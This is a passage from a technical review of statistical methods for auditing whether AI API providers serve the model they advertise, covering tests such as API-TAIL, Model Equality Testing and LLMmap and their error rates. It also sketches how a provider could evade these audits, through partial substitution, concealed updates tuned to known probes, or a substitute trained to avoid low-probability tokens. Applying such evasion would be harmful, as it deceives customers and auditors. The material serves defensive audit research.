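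The reference model proposes numerical facts in 15 subject areas. The auditor keeps those it answers consistently, usually dropping any that a small contrast model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the reference model again and counts how often it disagrees with its own stored answers. From this count the auditor calculates p₀, an upper limit on the reference's disagreement rate at 99% confidence. If the served model gives k mismatches in n valid answers, the test flags it when

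Pr(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and rate p₀.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three of 224 repeated answers (1.3%) differed. That makes p₀ about 4.4%, and the test flags a relay with at least 16 mismatches (7.1%). If mismatches are independent and honest relays disagree no more often than the official service, the false-alarm rate is at most 6%: 5% from the test and 1% from the chance that p₀ is too low. However, the auditor sends ten questions per request, so one disturbance can affect several answers and violate the independence assumption.

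The wide margin protects honest relays but can hide partial substitution. In the running example, suppose the cheaper model disagrees on 40% of probes. Sending it 10% of requests raises the expected mismatch rate from 1.3% to about 5.2%, which would usually pass. Fang and colleagues developed a more sensitive version that queries the served model twice and compares the answers request by request. They simulated partial substitution by mixing stored answers from eight pairs of models. Detection reached 95% only when the relay substituted 15% of requests for the easiest pair and 55% for the hardest.

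In the main experiment, which used 16 models, the test flagged all 155 cases in which a model was completely replaced by one in the same or a lower price tier, and none of the 16 honest endpoints. Another round in September 2026, with newer models including GPT-6 Astra, flagged none of 28 honest endpoints.

The 155 swaps exclude another 85 in which the relay serves a model from a higher price tier than the one it advertises. Fang and colleagues left these out because a relay has little financial reason to make them. That is sensible if the adversary wants to save money, but one who wants to change the answers might well pay for a stronger model. The test missed 13 of the 85, which makes the miss rate 5.4% over all 240 swaps. Ten of the misses involved probes for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, because a stronger model can reproduce many of its correct answers.

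Whether the test should flag quantized models also depends on what the auditor wants to detect. It flagged none of nine quantized deployments, which Fang and colleagues present as robustness to honest variation. A customer whose contract specifies full precision would count all nine as misses. A more sensitive test, which compared the answers to each probe individually, distinguished four of the nine from the reference.

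The test also worked when the researchers turned the fill-in-the-blank questions into ordinary ones, sent them one at a time, or asked for names instead of numbers. With new reference answers for each format, it caught all ten substitutions tried in each and raised no false alarms. Varying the format makes probes harder to recognize, but Fang and colleagues state that the test does not offer cryptographic security against a provider that recognizes them perfectly. In their experiment with false identities, they told 15 other models to present themselves as Claude Opus 4.6, but compared each model only with its own earlier answers. The experiment therefore measured false alarms and did not show whether a disguised substitute could pass as Opus.

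### What a run of detections shows

The formula for an event that never appears in n trials also applies to misses. If a test with a fixed threshold catches all 100 altered models drawn independently from a population, its miss rate for that population is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

The same formula gives a limit of 0.5% for AgentProv's 630 detections, but the 630 pairs came from only 36 models, each of which appears in 35 pairs. The 36 models form only 18 pairs if none is used twice, and 18 detections give a limit of 15%. The full set contains more information than 18 pairs but less than 630 independent ones, so a fair limit lies between 0.5% and 15%. This range assumes that the 36 models are a random sample of those a provider might use. It also covers only swaps between different models, so it does not apply to a model that someone has fine-tuned to misbehave on one topic.

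The bound does not cover an attack that the adversary chooses after private testing. If 3% of fine-tuned versions escape detection no matter which probes the auditor draws, a provider with the published code has a 95% chance of finding one within 99 attempts. If escaping detection depends only on which probes the auditor draws, a version that passes in private is no more likely than the others to pass with new probes. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to test each altered model with many sets of probes and publish the results for each model separately.

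### What a stronger claim would need

Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the results, because the choice can change the number of errors. Fang and colleagues tried replacing their usual rule with a fixed margin above the reference model's own disagreement rate. With a margin of one percentage point, the test flagged two of the 16 honest endpoints, and with a margin of seven points it missed one of the 155 substitutions. Margins of four to six points gave no errors. Someone who chose a five-point margin after seeing these results could report no errors, but the choice would fit those 16 models and might fail on others. Fang and colleagues avoided this in their main test by calculating each threshold from separate calibration data.

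Preregistration lets readers verify that researchers planned an experiment before collecting data. The researchers publish the detection threshold, the alterations they will try, the honest configurations they will include and the number of runs. They can keep the probes secret by publishing only a cryptographic digest of the probe list, which later proves that nobody changed the list.

The experiment also needs enough honest runs to bound the false-alarm rate. The 44 honest endpoints in the two rounds of KBF tests produced no false alarms, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.6%, even if all 44 count as independent. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% requires 299 honest runs without a false alarm. These runs should cover the range of hardware, software and prompts that the auditor has agreed to tolerate.

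Independent testing can expose problems that a method's developers missed. Fang and colleagues ran the released code of *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, and it flagged four of 16 honest endpoints. If the true rate were 1%, four or more false alarms would occur in fewer than two of every 100,000 such experiments. However, Fang and colleagues developed a rival test and so had little incentive to make a competing method perform well. Results from a neutral team would be more convincing.

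To support a claim about adversaries who know the test, a team should try to defeat the test. The team would receive the method, the code, sample probes and a stated budget, and would submit altered models for the auditor to test with probes the team hasn't seen. The report should then give the result of the best attack, since a real adversary would use that one. If every attack fails, the auditor can claim that the test withstood a team with that access and budget. The auditor can't use the formula for random samples to calculate a miss rate from these failures, because the team chooses each attack based on what it learned from earlier ones.

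## Audits of live services

Controlled experiments cover only the honest variation that researchers thought to include. Audits of live services test real providers whose chips, serving software, default prompts and decoding settings are unknown to the auditor. They can show whether a threshold set in the laboratory still gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, but they can't measure the miss rate β, because nobody outside the providers knows which of them serve an altered model. For example, B3IT detected eight changes on live endpoints, and only one has a documented explanation.

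### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, three researchers at Stanford University used the test from *Model Equality Testing* to audit 31 endpoints at nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models from Meta. This *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The auditor usually uses 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the endpoint and ten from a trusted copy of the model. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. To learn how large it gets by chance, the auditor repeatedly compares two sets of answers from the trusted copy.

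In the researchers' own simulations, the median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The simulated alterations were quantization and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical mark in the text. Power varied widely. Against an 8-bit copy, it was 100% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but 8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, hardly better than the false-alarm rate.

For the live audit, the researchers accepted two configurations as honest, the published weights at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision. The test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both at the 1% significance level. If an endpoint matches one of the configurations, the test wrongly finds a difference from that one at most 1% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is also at most 1%. The researchers ran the test on ten sets of answers and failed an endpoint if the test flagged at least five of them.

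Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Some results were close. Amazon's Llama 3 70B failed with a flag rate of 58%, while Replicate's passed with 48%. These results are now dated, and one company, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the study.

A failed test shows that the text differed from both references, but not why. The test is very sensitive to temperature. In simulations, it detected a setting of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97% of the time. Either a decoding setting or altered weights could explain why Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes decoding changes from its audits because a provider that charges by the token earns nothing extra from them.

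Endpoints that failed did not always perform worse than the reference model. The researchers accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit configurations of the reference Llama 3.1 8B as honest, and these scored 67% and 39% on 20 coding problems. Perplexity's version scored 6%, but Amazon's scored 52%, which is between the two reference scores.

A pass is weak evidence for some models. Under the combined rule, the test's power against an 8-bit copy was zero for Llama 3 8B and 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, and it passed for all four models. Low power could explain the passes for the two smaller models. (Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

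The researchers also had to work out part of the reference configuration. Standard software inserts the current date into the prompt template for Llama 3.1, but the token counts that providers returned matched an older template without the date, so the researchers used that one instead. With the standard template, they might have wrongly failed honest providers in the audit. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template with the date, so a later audit would have needed a new reference.

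### Checking an audit against known cases

Auditors can estimate a test's error rates by running it on endpoints they set up themselves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) for an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models in regions where the developers don't offer access. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of 24 endpoints at three services, 11 matched a model other than the advertised one.

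The auditors then built three honest endpoints and three that served a substitute. LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%. For *Model Equality Testing*, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. A 3% false-alarm rate would produce, on average, fewer than one false mismatch among 24 honest endpoints, so chance alone can't explain 11 mismatches. However, three honest endpoints run by the auditors can't represent all the ways other companies might honestly serve a model.

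In two of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap identified a more expensive model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A reseller would lose money on such a swap, so LLMmap may have misidentified these models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports but doesn't prove a claim about which model is running.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite problem. LLMmap matched it correctly at all three services, so a customer who relied on the fingerprint alone would have accepted them. But the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37%. The researchers do not identify the cause.

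### How API-TAIL scores an answer

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by a team at TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the situation in the running example. The auditor feeds each returned answer through a local copy of the reference model, which gives a probability for every possible token at each position. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Let sₜ be the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ the average surprisal that the reference model would produce there, and σₜ² the variance. The score of the answer is

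z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²).

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the reference model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. On average, it will choose the unlikely token three times. An answer that contains that token three times scores 0, and one that contains it eight times scores just over 3. If scores followed a normal distribution, 0.13% of the reference model's own answers would score above 3, but about 0.8% would actually do so. This is a good reason to set the threshold by simulation, as the researchers do.

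The full test has four steps:

1. The auditor scores 200 answers, each to a different prompt, at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01.
2. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores add up to the number closest to zero.
3. At that temperature, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3.
4. The test flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold that covers every honest configuration on the auditor's list.

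Step 2, the *temperature alignment*, removes shifts that affect all the answers together. Without it, if the provider samples at temperature 0.5 and the auditor assumes 1, the answers contain fewer unlikely tokens than expected, so all the scores drop, which can hide a substitute. If the provider samples at a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, genuine answers look suspicious. A cheaper model that answers 10% of requests barely affects the alignment. In one experiment, it moved the estimated temperature from 0.498 to 0.567, and the substitute's most unusual answers still stood out.

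Maximum likelihood, the more common way to estimate a temperature, gives more weight to answers whose surprisal varies more. Alignment weights all answers equally, which kept the count lower for honest configurations that a change in temperature doesn't fully describe, such as a repetition penalty. For long answers from a Qwen model, maximum likelihood raised the threshold from 5 answers to 10 and cut the power from 69% to about 6%.

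The threshold in step 4 is the one described earlier for a composite null. It is high enough to keep the simulated false alarm rate at or below 5% under every configuration on the list. The threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

The test needs far fewer than the 6,800 requests of the running example because the reference model's answers rarely score high. Suppose 1% of its answers score above 3, compared with half of the substitute's answers. If the substitute handles 10% of requests, the auditor expects about 12 such answers in 200, and the count exceeds a threshold of 7 about 90% of the time. If only a quarter of the substitute's answers score that high, the detection rate falls to a little over a third.

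### False alarms on 26 real endpoints

The researchers collected answers from 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They used two sets of requests, one with a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 30 tokens, and one with the provider's default settings and a limit of 400 tokens. They then simulated 4,000 audits of each endpoint by drawing from the stored answers.

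The highest false-alarm rates for any Qwen endpoint were 3.5% on short answers and 0.2% on long ones. For Gemma, they were 0.3% on short answers and 6.9% on long ones. All are below the researchers' limit of 10%, and only three of the 26 endpoints exceeded 1% in either format. The researchers fixed the thresholds before scoring any of the collected answers, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit these results.

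Nobody verified that the 26 endpoints were honest. The researchers relied on metadata, documentation and a 20-prompt check of whether the provider respects the requested temperature. The highest rate among the honest endpoints is at most 6.9% even if some of the 26 were cheating, because 6.9% is the maximum for the whole group. Any cheating endpoint among them would be a missed detection, and the study can't count these.

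The choice of which endpoints to exclude matters more. The researchers excluded ten that used the 4-bit format FP4, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged one endpoint with an added prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With long Gemma answers, it flagged some of the excluded endpoints in more than 30% of audits. A regulator who considers these services honest would count those flags as false alarms and find the rate far too high.

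The false-alarm rate also depends on which configurations the auditor lists as honest. When the researchers removed five configurations with penalties for repeated words from the list, the false-alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. They had included penalties partly because they had found one on that endpoint in an earlier study. An auditor who didn't know this might have accused the developer of not serving its own model.

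Even if the 26 endpoints were a random sample of honest ones, up to 11% of honest endpoints could plausibly exceed the 10% limit. The 4,000 simulated audits per endpoint don't narrow this range, because they reuse the same answers and can't show how an endpoint changes from month to month.

### Power against 10% substitution

To measure power, the researchers had to simulate cheating by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers that the reference model had generated on their own machine. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that flagged a provider substituting 10% of its answers.

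| Reference | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
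| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. This is strong for a test that uses only text, costs at most 16 cents in API charges, and needs two to eight minutes on a GPU. All three weaker results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the reference model. It has the same number of parameters, so a provider would probably save little computation by substituting it.

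The zero power is still a serious weakness. The test had 69% power on long answers when the same substitute came from another provider. With the developer's version, power stayed at zero with 400 requests and reached only 7% when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. The researchers don't explain the difference. Since both providers claim to run the same model, default decoding settings are a likely cause. For instance, settings that discard unlikely tokens would also remove some of the tokens the test checks for.

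The power figures also depend on where the genuine answers came from. In a real audit, the provider would generate them with its own decoding settings and software. Nobody has measured the test's power on a live service known to be substituting answers.

### Why two earlier tests had no power

The researchers also applied adapted versions of *Model Equality Testing* and of the rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues to the short answers. They gave both tests the same list of honest configurations and the same rule for setting thresholds. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, neither test detected any substitution.

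Both tests measure the overall shift between the provider's answers and the reference model's. Changing the temperature shifts every answer, while 10% substitution affects only one in ten. Once the auditor accepts a range of temperatures and penalties as honest, the threshold has to exceed the largest shift these settings cause, so the smaller shift from partial substitution goes undetected.

The zeros don't show that the tests fail at the tasks they were designed for. *Model Equality Testing* accepted only two honest configurations in its own live audit, and the rank test assumes that the auditor knows the decoding settings. The comparison also aligned the temperature for only one test, API-TAIL, which had no power in most of the main settings without that alignment.

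The team that made the adaptations also developed the competing method. Their version of *Model Equality Testing* used two answers per prompt instead of ten. In a separate check they ran with ten answers per prompt, the test still had zero power against two substitutes at rates of up to 25%. A neutral team could settle the comparison by applying the same temperature correction to all three tests.

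### Identifiers and referential stability

Auditors wouldn't have to infer changes from text if a provider's labels reliably identified what it was serving. Ristea and Mavroudis call this property *referential stability*. They define a *resolution* r as a mapping from an identifier i, such as a model name, to a system configuration. The identifier is stable over a context C, such as a period of time or a group of users, if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. An identifier that leads to more than one "materially different" configuration is unstable.

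Ristea and Mavroudis tested OpenAI's system_fingerprint, the most detailed label available. OpenAI returns this short code with an answer and says it identifies the backend configuration that handled the request. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, using one account and keeping the prompt, seed and settings fixed.

| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
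|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated model names are supposed to refer to fixed versions, but even the most consistent one returned 37 different codes across 11,600 answers. Two of those answers picked at random would have different codes at least 81% of the time. An auditor who treated every change of code as a sign of tampering would therefore raise alarms constantly.

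This is a problem for *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten companies that resell access to models. One of its indicators of silent model switching is the number of different codes in a 25-turn conversation. If codes vary between turns as much as they did in the study by Ristea and Mavroudis, an honest gateway to OpenAI's models would nearly always return several different codes. The audit's findings also rest on other evidence, including the content of answers.

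The changing codes don't show that OpenAI changed any weights. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, and a configuration includes hardware and serving software as well as the model. A company that spreads requests over many groups of machines could run identical weights on all of them and still return dozens of codes. Ristea and Mavroudis didn't compare the answers behind different codes, so they can't tell whether any two configurations were materially different. By their definition, the study therefore shows that the code is a poor identifier, but it doesn't establish whether the model names are unstable.

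The codes aren't random, however. The name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version OpenAI's documentation says it pointed to. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared none with any other name. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface, so auditors are losing this limited source of information.

### Concealed updates

Ristea and Mavroudis also describe an adversary they call a *concealed update*. The provider changes the configuration and then tunes the new one to give the old answers on the probes an auditor is likely to use. It can learn these probes from public benchmarks or its own request logs. The provider considers the new configuration the same product, so it doesn't regard the change as a substitution.

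Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the auditor can't detect such an update even with unlimited queries. That is true if the provider knows or can recognize all the probes. But if the auditor draws fresh probes after the update and the provider can't tell them from ordinary requests, the earlier calculations apply and the auditor can detect any change that affects enough prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that auditors keep their probes private, replace them regularly, and send them from varied accounts and locations.

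A provider that knows how *API-TAIL* works might be able to evade it without recognizing any probes. It could lower the substitute's temperature or train the substitute to avoid tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, so that fewer answers score above 3. None of the 16 settings in the power experiment included a substitute tuned this way.
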